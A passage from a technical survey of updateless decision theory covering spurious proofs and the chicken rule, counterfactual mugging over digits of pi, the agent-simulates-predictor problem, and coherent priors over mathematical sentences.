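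A valid proof can lead an agent to choose the worse action. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) has a helper program give the agent a proof that a certain action is best. The agent takes that action if the proof is valid. He constructs a helper whose valid proof makes the agent accept 5 when it could have had 10. He adds that this can happen by accident when the better action's payoff takes a long calculation, because the proof for that action gets longer while the spurious one stays the same length. The digit in the mugging also takes a long calculation, so an agent that favours short proofs is at particular risk.

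Nesov's remedy is the chicken rule. Before comparing utilities, the agent checks whether the axioms prove that it won't take some action, and if they do, it takes that action. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, shows why this works. If the axioms proved that the agent won't take action a, the agent would take a, and the axioms would have proved something false. So sound axioms never prove that the agent won't take an action. They also never prove two different utilities for the same action, because together these would prove that the agent doesn't take it.

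Benson-Tilsen proves that the kind of agent he studies, which checks possible utilities in a fixed order, is guaranteed the best result only if it checks the highest possible utility first for every action. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. He isn't satisfied with this remedy, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could delete it.

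The agent can affect its own action but not the digit. An agent that finds a proof that it will refuse can pay and make the proof's conclusion false. Sound axioms therefore can't prove which action it will take, so it can sensibly ask what would happen if it paid. But it can't make the 10,000th digit odd. The chicken rule keeps the agent from knowing its choice in advance but doesn't remove its knowledge of the digit. In the mugging, an agent that follows the rule proves that paying yields −$100 and refusing yields 0, so it refuses.

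### Halting oracles and provability logic

A fixed maximum proof length is an arbitrary number in the agent's code. Slepnev's 2011 model removes it by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof of a statement stops only if there is one, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether any statement is provable. No computer can do this, but the model is meant to define the best action. It defines this as the action that the axioms prove to be best, if there is one.

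The model also assumes that the agent has the complete source code of itself and its world, and that the axioms are sound. The agent can then find copies of itself in the world program without being told where they are. It takes even a disguised copy into account if the axioms prove that the copy gives the same output as the agent. But the oracle has no limit on proof length, so it determines whether every digit is even or odd, including digits that no physical computer could reach. The agent therefore refuses to pay in every mugging over an even digit.

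A later reformulation replaces the oracle with provability logic, which *A primer on provability logic* describes as propositional logic with an added symbol that means "provable in Peano arithmetic (PA)". Agents and worlds become formulas. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that provably leads to each, and takes the first one it finds. PA proves that "the 10,000th digit is even" is equivalent to the constant "true", so any formula for the mugging simplifies to one in which paying just loses the agent $100.

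One can also describe these agents as considering a restricted kind of impossible world. A model of PA is a collection of objects in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but others contain additional, infinitely large "numbers". The agent concludes that paying yields −$100 if this holds in every model in which it pays. The agent actually refuses, so these models describe something that doesn't happen. But the 10,000th digit of pi is 8 in all of them, so none gives the agent a reason to pay.

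These worlds can be strange even for the agent's own actions. In a model where the agent takes an action it doesn't really take, it may do so because of the chicken rule, and the model then contains an infinitely long "proof" that the agent won't take that action. Suppose one action gives the best outcome unless it is provable that the agent won't take it, in which case it gives the worst, and a second action always gives something in between. In every model where the agent takes the first action, it gets the worst outcome, so it takes the second, although in reality the first would have been better.

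### Reasoning about somebody else's program

A logically updateless agent would need to work out what follows if the digit is odd, as well as what follows if it pays. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein looked for a general method of reasoning from impossible suppositions. They point out that some of these seem to make sense. For example, if P were equal to NP, so that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly, much of the internet's encryption would fail. That claim would still seem right after someone proved that P and NP differ.

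A first attempt uses a graph with a node for the output of the agent's algorithm and arrows to whatever depends on it. The agent evaluates an action by setting this node to the action and recalculating the rest. One could extend this to the mugging by adding a node for the digit and giving both outcomes equal probability, regardless of the digit's calculated value. The agent would then pay.

But no one has a general method for drawing such a graph. The method would have to recognise the same algorithm in two programs written in different languages, and handle an opponent who copies the agent only 80 percent of the time. Soares and Fallenstein also have no rule for how changing one algorithm's output affects another that is correlated with it but never refers to it. When the coin is a digit of pi, these difficulties apply to every program that calculates pi.

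Their second attempt is a proof-based agent much like Slepnev's, with a halting oracle and a list of outcomes from best to worst. They show that this agent gets the best outcome it can prove attainable, but that the method fails when applied to a different program. Suppose a program always chooses "low", which yields 1, when it could have chosen "medium" for 2 or "high" for 3. The program provably never chooses "medium", so "choosing medium yields 3" is a theorem, and the method recommends "medium" if it considers "medium" before "high".

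*What a reduction of "could" could look like* has the same restriction. Slepnev says that his result explains only an agent's suppositions about itself, and that an agent reasoning this way about another agent would "fail miserably". The result therefore doesn't cover suppositions about the digit, which is the output of a program other than the agent. Omega has the same problem when it asks what the agent would have done if the digit's parity had been different.

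Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. In Dai's formulation, the agent conditions on the statement that its algorithm follows a given policy. An omniscient agent may be able to deduce that it won't follow that policy, and evaluating the policy then requires dividing by zero. Benson-Tilsen notes that the natural counterpart of the chicken rule, which is to take any action that has probability 0, may only raise that probability to something infinitely small. In the mugging, a complete repair would make conditioning on "I pay" well defined, but conditioning on "the digit is odd" would still give 0/0.

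An agent can choose badly even if its probabilities favour true statements. One reader of Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that yields 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An agent that is nearly certain that action 1 yields 1 and action 2 yields 5 will take action 2. Both beliefs are true when read as "if … then" statements, the first because the agent never takes action 1.

### Undecided sentences and doubtful axioms

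The derivation applies only to sentences that the agent's axioms prove or refute. A coherent prior can give even odds to a sentence that the axioms leave undecided. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a method by Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano for building a coherent prior. The method starts with an empty theory and goes through all possible axioms, skipping any that the theory already proves or refutes. For each of the others, it adds either the axiom or its negation at random.

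Suppose Omega uses the consistency of PA as its coin, and the agent accepts only PA, which can't settle the question if PA is consistent. An agent that gives each answer a probability of 1/2 expects $4,950 from a policy of paying. If it later adopts stronger axioms that prove PA consistent, it can still keep to that policy, so logical updatelessness is meaningful for this agent. The case resembles a physical coin because both answers are compatible with everything the agent first accepted. Omega can't find the answer just by running a calculation, the way it can find a digit.

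Peano arithmetic proves no definite utility for paying. A proof-based agent that chooses the action with the highest proved utility therefore refuses to pay, and Slepnev's 2011 agent, which needs a proved utility for every action, gives no answer.

A coherent agent could also doubt the axioms. Let T be the finite list of axioms used to calculate the digit. T and "odd" contradict each other, so P(odd) can be at most 1 − P(T). Paying is worthwhile when P(odd) is above 1/101. An agent that is 98 percent sure of T and splits the other 2 percent evenly between the parities gives "odd" 1 percent, so it values paying at $1. But its doubt has to extend to the elementary rules of calculation, and it would be paying for the sake of worlds where those rules fail. It is hard to say what Omega's prediction, or $10,000, would mean in such worlds.

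The remaining option is to keep the axioms and give up coherence, for example by putting weight on an inconsistent theory such as PA plus "the 10,000th digit is odd". The agent can then assign even odds to the digit's parity and adopt a policy of paying. But such a theory proves everything, so the agent also needs a rule for which of its proofs to count.

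## Agent simulates predictor: losing by knowing too much

In Nesov's problem, an agent that has computed the digit refuses to pay and, by its own estimate, loses nothing. In agent simulates predictor (ASP), an agent that computes too much gets $1,000 where a much simpler program would get $1,000,000. This loss occurs in the actual world, so an agent can regret it without caring about impossible worlds.

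Agent simulates predictor (ASP) is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can one-box, taking only a closed box that holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected that choice, or two-box, also taking an open box that holds $1,000.

The predictor usually knows more than the player. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) solves the case where the player believes that the predictor reasons correctly from all the player's data, and perhaps from other data too. Whether one-boxing is best then depends on what the player believes about the extra data.

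Gary Drescher reversed the advantage in April 2010 with a predictor that has far less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't run the agent's program, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much the agent can compute. But the agent can run the predictor's program from start to finish. Slepnev published the problem in 2011 in *Example decision theory problem*. Drescher commented there that Dai and others had already found the same difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

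Drescher's agent uses UDT, and the game goes as follows.

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether the closed box is full or empty.
2. The agent now gives that result a probability of 1. Supposing that it one-boxes or two-boxes doesn't change a probability of 1, so it treats the contents of the box as independent of its choice.
3. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever is in the closed box, so the agent decides to two-box.
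4. The predictor can't carry out the agent's simulation, but it can follow steps 1 to 3 in outline. It concludes that the agent will two-box and leaves the closed box empty.
5. The agent's simulation therefore shows an empty box. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is right about the agent, and the agent's simulation of the predictor is accurate. But a program that always one-boxes would have got $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can predict what it will do. Empirical updatelessness doesn't help, because the agent learned the contents of the box by calculation.

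Before running its simulation, a logically updateless agent would choose a policy that covers both possible results. If the predictor can work out which policy the agent has, the four policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| One-box whatever the simulation shows | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box whatever the simulation shows | $1,000 |
| One-box if the box is full, two-box if it is empty | $1,000,000 or $1,000, since either prediction would come true |
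| Two-box if the box is full, one-box if it is empty | No prediction can be right |

The best policy is to always one-box. A reader of Slepnev's post made a similar suggestion, that the agent one-box while fully expecting the box to be empty. An agent that reliably did this would find the box full.

### Stronger axioms against more computing power

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes the problem by letting one party search through far more proofs while the other starts from stronger axioms. The first uses PA, and the second uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound.

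The results rest on a lemma about programs that output either 1 or 2. If ZFC has a short proof that such a program finishes within N steps, then ZFC also has a short proof that the program outputs 1 exactly when PA proves that it does. "Short" here means about as long as the number N written out, which is far shorter than a record of the program's run. The lemma holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound, and because PA can prove what the program outputs by writing out every step of its run. A party that uses ZFC can therefore reason about the outcome of a long calculation without doing it.

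Suppose first that the agent has the stronger axioms. It searches ZFC proofs up to length N for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. Omega searches PA proofs of any length. It fills the box if it proves that the agent one-boxes, and otherwise leaves it empty. By the lemma, the agent can prove that Omega fills the box exactly when the agent one-boxes. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that it can get $1,001,000. It does find a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it one-boxes, and Omega fills the box.

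If the two search methods are swapped, Omega searches ZFC proofs up to the length limit and the agent can search all PA proofs. If Omega fills the box, the agent can trace Omega's program and prove in PA that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, so it two-boxes. If Omega leaves the box empty, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and proves no higher payoff for either action, so the agent again two-boxes. ZFC has a short proof that the agent two-boxes in both cases, so Omega finds it and leaves the box empty.

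| Agent's search | Omega's search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs | One-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | Two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

With ZFC, the agent proves that Omega's prediction will match whatever it chooses. With PA, it proves that the box is empty.

A comment on the post suggests that an agent using PA may be right to two-box, because it can't prove that Omega's axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, Omega might prove anything, and the contents of the box might have nothing to do with the agent's choice. The commenter was still worried that PA proves that one-boxing yields $0 but doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. Both statements are true because the agent never one-boxes, but the agent proves only the first.

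The obvious remedy is to give the agent an axiom that Omega's system is consistent. A reader of *Example decision theory problem* pointed out that if each party had such an axiom about the other, both systems would be inconsistent. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency. Suppose systems S and T each prove that the other is consistent. S can then prove that if S were inconsistent, T could prove this too, which would contradict T's theorem that S is consistent and make T inconsistent. Since S also proves that T is consistent, S proves its own consistency and must therefore be inconsistent. The same argument applies to T. The reader thought it unfair for Omega to have an axiom that the agent can't also have.

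*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, removes the length limit N. The party with ZFC gets a halting oracle, so it can tell whether any given statement has a ZFC proof. The party with PA gets a second-level oracle, so it can tell whether any given statement is provable from PA together with every true statement of the form "all numbers have property X", where X can be checked by a finite calculation. The consistency of PA is one such true statement.

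As before, the agent that uses ZFC gets $1,000,000 and the agent with the second-level oracle gets $1,000. A more powerful oracle therefore does not solve ASP. It makes the model cleaner, because the outcome no longer depends on the choice of limit, but it assumes devices that nobody could build. In a finite version, both parties have limits, one much higher than the other.

These models show that an agent does well if its axioms are strong enough for it to trust the predictor. They don't help an agent that meets a predictor with stronger axioms than its own.

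### Deciding in a way the predictor can follow

Alex Mennen proposed that the agent commit to letting a weaker reasoning system make the decision. The predictor can follow the weaker system's reasoning, so it would see that the system one-boxes and would fill the box.

This assumes that the agent commits before it simulates the predictor, or at least commits by reasoning that the predictor can follow. Otherwise the agent learns what is in the box, sees no reason to use a weaker system, and two-boxes, which the predictor can also foresee.

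The proposal is less secure when the predictor also has stronger axioms. A commenter suggested that the agent might treat its own two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. An inconsistent predictor could prove that the agent one-boxes and fill the box by mistake, so two-boxing would seem to offer a chance at $1,001,000. Mennen had no proof that his agent avoids this error. He thought it would behave sensibly only if it didn't trust itself too much, but that limited self-trust would be disastrous when an agent has to plan a series of decisions. He wanted to replace the conditional expectations in his method with something more like logical counterfactuals, but did not know how to define them.

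An agent could also keep all its reasoning power but choose its policy early, before it has computed enough to simulate the predictor. This leaves open how early it should choose.

### Is the problem fair?

If a game pays $1,000,000 to anyone who chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet, losing it isn't evidence of a bad decision theory. Two-boxers sometimes say that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way. The usual reply is that the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides.

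*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* accepts this reply for Newcomb's problem but doubts that it works for ASP. The predictor in ASP can follow an agent only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so the payoff can depend on the algorithm as well as the decision. In a related problem that makes this explicit, the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes that it will two-box if it hasn't finished. An agent that one-boxes at once gets $1,000,000, but one that thinks for N + 1 steps and then one-boxes gets nothing.

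The objection is weaker against Drescher's own version, where the predictor correctly forecasts the agent's choice. The predictor leaves the box empty because the agent will two-box, not because the agent has computed too much. An agent that ran the same simulation and was certain to one-box anyway could still get $1,000,000, as long as the predictor could determine that the simulation wouldn't change the agent's choice.

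Another defence uses a long series of ASP problems in which both parties know the earlier outcomes. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve as it computes longer. It learns the agent's tendencies from the series, whatever the agent's source code, so only the agent's policy matters. But the payoff in any single game then depends on whether the predictor has seen enough similar games.

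One reader of Slepnev's post argued that ASP is ill-posed because it confuses a strategy, which maps observations to decisions, with a decision theory, which selects a strategy for a given world. If the predictor is part of the world, the reader argued, it may examine only the strategy, so a decision theory that compares strategies will choose one-boxing. But this excludes Drescher's case, where the predictor reasons about how the agent arrives at its strategy. Slepnev generally answered such objections by saying that people learn more by following an assumption to its consequences than by arguing about whether to make it.

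Another response is that two-boxing is right even though it pays badly. By simulating the predictor, the agent in effect makes the closed box transparent, and Wolfgang Schwarz holds that two-boxing is rational when both boxes are transparent, although one-boxers end up richer. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that evidential decision theorists' wealth in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate their theory, because they don't have the same success in other problems. By this standard, a rule against simulating anything would be a poor solution to ASP, because it would also stop an agent from computing the digit before a straight bet, where computing first adds $50 to the expected value. A good solution has to make the agent one-box in ASP and still let it use what it computes in other problems.

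### Playing repeatedly

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies agents using learning theory, doubts that ASP calls for updatelessness. In her view, an agent starts out ignorant and has to learn from experience that a predictor is reliable. Suppose the agent plays many rounds, and the predictor fills the closed box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round. Two-boxing then gains $1,000 now but loses $1,000,000 in the next round. This is worthwhile only if the agent values money in the next round at less than a thousandth of money now. Kosoy accepts that an agent that impatient should two-box, but any more patient agent can learn to one-box.

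Demski replied that this leaves out the last round. An agent that knows it will never meet another predictor has no future rewards to protect, so it two-boxes, and even a weak predictor can predict this. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Over ten rounds, the agent would get $10,000 instead of $10,000,000. Demski also thought impatience was the wrong explanation. If both parties can think before the first round, an agent disposed to one-box gets more money in that round, so even an impatient agent would prefer to have that disposition.

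Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. If the agent is much more powerful, it can simulate the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. If it has learned to trust predictors by meeting many of them, it has also learned that one-boxing leads to a full box. Demski answered that the agent could make itself unpredictable but has no reason to, so the predictor need not expect this. He added that an agent can practise on small invented problems before it faces a real one, and might learn from them that deciding early sometimes gives a better outcome.

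Kosoy thought this sounded fairly reasonable and described how a learning agent might do it. In each round, the predictor simulates the agent and succeeds unless the agent runs programs that take too much computation for the predictor to follow. The agent can learn the partial rule that if it runs no such programs and one-boxes, the box will be full. Following this rule guarantees $1,000,000 a round. The agent may also learn exactly how the predictor's output depends on the agent's internal state, but that knowledge alone guarantees only the $1,000 from two-boxing, so it doesn't replace the partial rule. The proposal assumes that the agent accounts for side effects of its own computing, such as becoming harder to predict.

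Demski and Kosoy nearly agreed on ASP. Repeated play removes the puzzle if the agent has enough relevant experience, and Demski's imagined practice is meant to supply that experience before a single encounter. Kosoy remained unconvinced that agents should do this by reasoning in formal logic. She also noted that the mugging is harder to learn, because an agent can't easily discover from experience how Omega treats it. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), she claimed that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, "basically solves all the paradoxes", including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging.

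### Who gains from ignoring what one knows

*Two Types of Updatelessness* (Demski, 2018) distinguishes problems like ASP from problems like the mugging. In ASP, the agent that decides as if it hadn't computed the prediction gets the money itself, which Demski calls all-upside updatelessness. In the mugging, the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in, and whether the policy is worth adopting depends on the prior. Demski calls this mixed-upside updatelessness.

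A commenter thought that in both problems the self that gains is a different possible self from the one choosing. The agent that has found the box empty doesn't get rich by one-boxing. But an agent that one-boxes would never have found the box empty, so its choice rules out the situation it seemed to be in. In the mugging, however, the agent that has seen tails exists whether or not it pays. Demski agreed and said that committing to one-box replaces one outcome with a better one, whereas committing to pay Omega is a gamble.

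Someone who accepts all-upside updatelessness but rejects the mixed kind chooses the policy that earns the most in the actual world and ignores what it would have earned in others.

| Problem | Updateless policy earns | Alternative earns |
|---|---|---|
| ASP | $1,000,000 from one-boxing | $1,000 from two-boxing |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | $9,900 from paying | $0 from refusing |
| Mugging with an even digit | −$100 from paying | $0 from refusing |

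One-boxing in ASP while refusing Omega is coherent, but it rules out a common reason for refusing. Many people refuse because they think only what can still happen should matter. An agent that has simulated the predictor and found the box empty can still get only $0 or $1,000, so by that reasoning it should two-box. Anyone who one-boxes in ASP is judging policies instead of acts, so to refuse Omega they have to say that money counts only if somebody receives it.

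They also need the predictor to be nearly perfect. If it is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000, but one in a hundred one-boxers gets nothing. One-boxing is still clearly the better policy, but its advantage is now an average over cases, as in the mugging.

A more serious difficulty is that the position isn't reflectively stable, since someone who holds it would still bind themselves today to pay in a mugging tomorrow. A commenter on Demski's post concluded that reflective consistency requires full updatelessness, and that theories without it aren't worth studying because an AI wouldn't keep them for long. Demski answered that reflective consistency and uncertainty about mathematics might be incompatible. In that case, it makes sense to examine the components of updatelessness separately and see which can be kept.

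He thought a theory could have only the all-upside kind, and cited an earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, as an example. He doubted that any natural theory would have only the mixed kind. He suggested using two mechanisms, one with strong guarantees for cases like ASP and a rougher one for cases like the mugging.

The same commenter then tried to build a proof-based agent that pays in a mugging with a logical coin. The agent uses short proofs, Omega uses medium ones that are long enough to simulate the agent, and settling the coin takes a long proof. For each action, the agent looks for a short proof of what it would earn on each outcome of the coin, and chooses the action with the highest total. There is a short proof that paying gives −$100 + $10,000 = $9,900. Refusing could look better only if Omega had a medium proof that the agent would pay when asked. But if the agent refuses,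 there is also a medium proof of that, and combining the two would settle the coin with a medium proof, contradicting the assumption that this takes a long one. So the agent pays.

The agent doesn't know that the coin is hard. For all it can prove, a medium proof might settle the coin in its favour, and Omega would then reward every agent, including those that refuse. The agent pays because it can prove a value only for paying, just as Slepnev's earlier agent, when its proofs were too short to settle the digit, refused because it could prove a value only for refusing. Demski suggested that an agent able to estimate probabilities for mathematical statements could guess that a coin is hard, from experience or from the assumptions behind cryptography.

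Estimated probabilities create another problem, which Demski illustrated with a mugging over whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Suppose the number is near 10^100 and has a factor that is hard to find. Omega asks for $100 because the number isn't prime, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been. The value of a policy of paying depends on how many simple tests the agent applies before it fixes its prior.

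| What the prior takes into account | Probability of a prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the number | 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| That it isn't divisible by 2 | 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| That it isn't divisible by 2 or 3 | 1 in 77 | +$32 |

An agent should refuse if it has done no tests and pay if it has done two. Further tests would raise the value of paying until the agent found the factor, and then that value would fall to −$100. Demski saw no clear line between knowing too little to choose a policy sensibly and knowing so much that the choice is no longer updateless.

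## Priors over mathematical sentences

In Demski's example of a large number that might be prime, whether the agent should pay depends on how many tests it runs before it fixes its prior. To settle such cases in advance, an agent needs a prior over mathematics, a rule that gives every mathematical sentence a probability. The agent could commit to a prior only if it could compute these probabilities. The prior would help in the mugging only if it left the digit uncertain. The prior would also have to determine what follows if the digit is odd, because otherwise the agent couldn't work out what Omega would pay.

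A logically updateless agent never revises its prior, but the prior's probabilities conditional on proofs still matter. The agent's policy covers every result it might compute, and in an ordinary problem such as the straight bet, the best policy is to act on each result as an agent that conditioned on it would. If conditioning on some proofs leads to bad probabilities, the policy will be bad in those cases too.

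### Coherence

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) defines coherence with two rules instead of Yuan's three. Logical truths have probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) builds in arithmetic by also giving probability 1 to every theorem of a theory such as PA.

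Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that any coherent prior that is certain of PA amounts to a set of weights on the complete, consistent theories that contain PA. A theory is complete if it contains either φ or "not φ" for every sentence φ. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it. All of these theories contain the sentence "the 10,000th digit of pi is even", so every choice of weights gives it probability 1.

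Gaifman also studied a condition requiring the probability that all numbers have a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that 0 through n all have it. Hutter and colleagues prove that a reasoner can learn general claims from examples exactly when its prior meets this condition and gives positive probability to every sentence that holds in some suitable model.

For an agent that is certain of PA, Gaifman's condition rules out even more uncertainty. The consistency of PA is the claim that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. If PA is consistent, then for each particular number, PA proves that the number doesn't encode such a proof. The agent therefore gives every instance probability 1, and Gaifman's condition requires it to give the general claim probability 1 as well. A coherent agent that doesn't meet the condition could use the consistency of PA as a logical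 coin, but an agent that meets it is certain of that coin's outcome too.

No program can compute a coherent prior that is certain of PA. Suppose that a program did compute such a prior P.

1. Write a program D that computes the probability of the sentence "D outputs 0". D outputs 1 if this probability is more than 1/2, and otherwise outputs 0. Standard techniques allow a program to refer to its own code in this way.
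2. If D outputs 1, PA can prove it by writing out D's run. "D outputs 0" then has probability 0, but D outputs 1 only if the probability is more than 1/2.
3. If D outputs 0, PA can prove that too. "D outputs 0" then has probability 1, but D outputs 0 only if the probability is at most 1/2.

Both cases are impossible, so there is no such program. By the same argument, no program that always gives an answer can separate the sentences PA proves from those it refutes.

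### Completing a theory at random

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes a coherent prior that a program can approach but not compute. A random process writes sentences one grammatical element at a time, which makes short sentences more likely than long ones. The process runs forever and discards any sentence that contradicts those it has already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it. A provable sentence can never contradict the kept sentences, so the process is certain to keep it eventually.

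Fallenstein and Christiano's process also builds a theory one sentence at a time, and it tosses a coin for each sentence that the theory so far leaves undecided. Neither process helps with the mugging. For example, let T be a single sentence that combines the axioms needed to calculate the 10,000th digit of pi. If the process starts with T and then reaches the sentence "the digit is odd", T refutes that sentence, so the process adds "the digit is even" without tossing a coin. "Even" therefore has probability 1, and the agent refuses to pay.

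The process could also start with no axioms. Suppose T and "the digit is odd" are the only two sentences it has to settle, and it tosses a fair coin whenever it has a choice.

| Resulting theory | Settles T first | Settles the digit first |
|---|---|---|
| T is true, digit even | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| T is false, digit even | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| T is false, digit odd | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| T is true, digit odd | 0 | 0 |

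The probability that the digit is odd is now 1/4 or 1/2, depending on the order, so a policy of paying is worth $2,425 or $4,950. But the digit is odd only in cases where the axioms of arithmetic fail, so this prior has the same drawback as doubting the axioms. Conditioning on T returns the probability of "odd" to 0.

### Stopping before the process is finished

Demski's program for approximating his prior spends a limited time t looking for contradictions among the sentences it has drawn. As it raises t over many runs, the share of runs that contain a given sentence approaches the sentence's true probability. With t fixed, T and "the digit is odd" can both remain in a run if finding the contradiction between them takes longer than t. An agent could therefore commit to one stage of the approximation.

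Good behaviour in the limit is compatible with almost any behaviour at a given stage. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a program could give a sentence arbitrary probabilities until it proved or refuted the sentence, and still approach a coherent prior. Demski's result does not guarantee that the probabilities at a particular stage are sensible enough to bet on.

Another way to preserve ignorance is to limit the sentences instead of the time. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013) describes a mathematician who considers only a finite set S of sentences. Two equivalent sentences must have equal probabilities only if a proof of their equivalence uses nothing outside S. If S contains the axioms and the two possible parities but not the steps of the calculation, the mathematician can assign probability 1/2 to the digit being odd. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical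 Probabilities* describes a scheme of Christiano's that also uses a finite set of sentences. It starts from a function that favours short sentences and picks the closest probabilities that satisfy a weakened consistency check. An agent could compute priors like these and commit to one, but it would first have to choose S, which determines which facts count as unknown.

Hahn's note also presents Christiano's serious objection to Demski's process. Let φ(1), φ(2) and so on be claims that no axiom connects, and suppose the agent learns that exactly 90 percent of the first 10^100 are true. An arbitrary one of these claims should then have a probability of about 0.9. But the process tosses fair coins for the claims it reaches first. After about 2 × 10^99 tosses, it has made 10^99 claims false, which is the limit, so it makes the rest true. Because it tends to reach claims with short descriptions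 first, it gives φ(1) a probability of about 1/2.

An agent that assigns φ(1) a probability of 0.5 when it should assign 0.9 could lose money in a counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because φ(1) is true and would have paid $200 had it been false. At a probability of 0.9, a policy of paying is worth 0.1 × $200 − 0.9 × $100 = −$70. At 0.5 it is worth $50, so the agent would commit to a policy it should reject. Digits of pi don't reveal this error, because 1/2 is a sensible probability for them anyway.

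Garrabrant and colleagues designed a variant of Demski's process to detect patterns. It draws random programs instead of random sentences and treats each program's output as a list of claims. They prove that its probabilities are inductively coherent, meaning roughly that they reflect any pattern a fast program can identify, not much later than that program identifies it. For example, if a fast program lists pairs of sentences that PA proves equivalent, the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair will converge, even if the proofs of equivalence are far too long to find.

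A program can compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so the guarantee implies that, for large enough n, the scheme is close to certain of that digit's parity by stage n. A logical coin at stage n would therefore have to be a digit much later than the nth. The guarantee also describes only a limit, so it doesn't establish how good the probabilities are at the stage when an agent would commit.

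### Theories with hidden contradictions

The workshop that produced *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* was looking for a prior that an algorithm could use, and it tried to put weight directly on inconsistent theories whose contradictions are hard to find. Whether an agent should care about what such theories describe is a separate question.

One attempt kept Fallenstein and Christiano's procedure but replaced consistency with local consistency, the absence of any *short* proof of a contradiction. PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd" can pass this test even if the digit is even. But the procedure can get stuck. Suppose that "short" means at most 100 lines, and that a theory has a 60-line proof that adding A leads to a contradiction and another 60-line proof that adding "not A" does. The theory is inconsistent, but combining the two proofs takes about 120 lines, so it passes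 the test. When the procedure reaches A, it can add neither A nor its negation. The participants considered adjusting the earlier probabilities, but they couldn't guarantee that these would ever converge.

Another attempt scored each complete theory by its "quality", the probability that it satisfies a local consistency constraint drawn at random from a given distribution. A consistent theory satisfies every constraint, so its quality is 1. The quality of a statement is the highest quality of any theory that contains it. "A counterfactually implies B" holds if "A and B" has the same quality as A, which means that a highest-quality theory containing A also contains B.

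Omega needs such a rule to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different, but this one can give opposite answers. Both "PA is consistent" and "PA is inconsistent" are compatible with the axioms of PA, so the two resulting theories have quality 1, and PA counterfactually implies both. If "the digit is odd and the agent pays" had the same quality as "the digit is odd and the agent refuses", the rule would likewise give Omega both answers.

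### Random proofs

The attempt that the notes describe as successful uses proofs instead of complete theories. A random process writes out proofs in a theory such as PA, with longer proofs less likely, and throws away the invalid ones. Write A for the agent's output and U for the resulting utility. The probability of utility u given action a is then

P(U = u | A = a) = Pr(a random proof shows "if A = a, then U = u") / Pr(a random proof shows "if A = a, then U = v" for some v).

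The division compares rival proofs by relative length, as Slepnev wanted. Suppose each extra symbol halves a proof's chance of appearing. If the natural proof of one utility has 100 symbols and a spurious proof of another has 120, the spurious one gets a probability of about one in a million. An agent can still estimate the consequences of an action it never takes, as long as the natural proof is shorter than the spurious ones.

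The same method works for an inconsistent theory such as PA plus "the 10,000th digit of pi is odd". This theory proves that paying yields any given utility, but, as with Slepnev's 2012 rule, the proofs that use the contradiction are very long. Almost all the random proofs therefore treat the digit as odd.

UDT 1.5, in which the agent chooses a program to run, as in Dai's UDT2, combines several theories T₁, T₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Let pᵢ(B, u) be the chance that a random valid proof in Tᵢ shows "if the agent runs program B, then U = u". Then

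P(U = u | B) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(B, u) / Σᵢ Σ_v wᵢ pᵢ(B, v),

V(B) = Σ_u u · P(U = u | B).

The agent looks for the program B with the highest V(B), runs it, and returns its output. If the agent receives an observation, it passes the observation to B, so choosing B amounts to choosing a policy, as in UDT 1.1.

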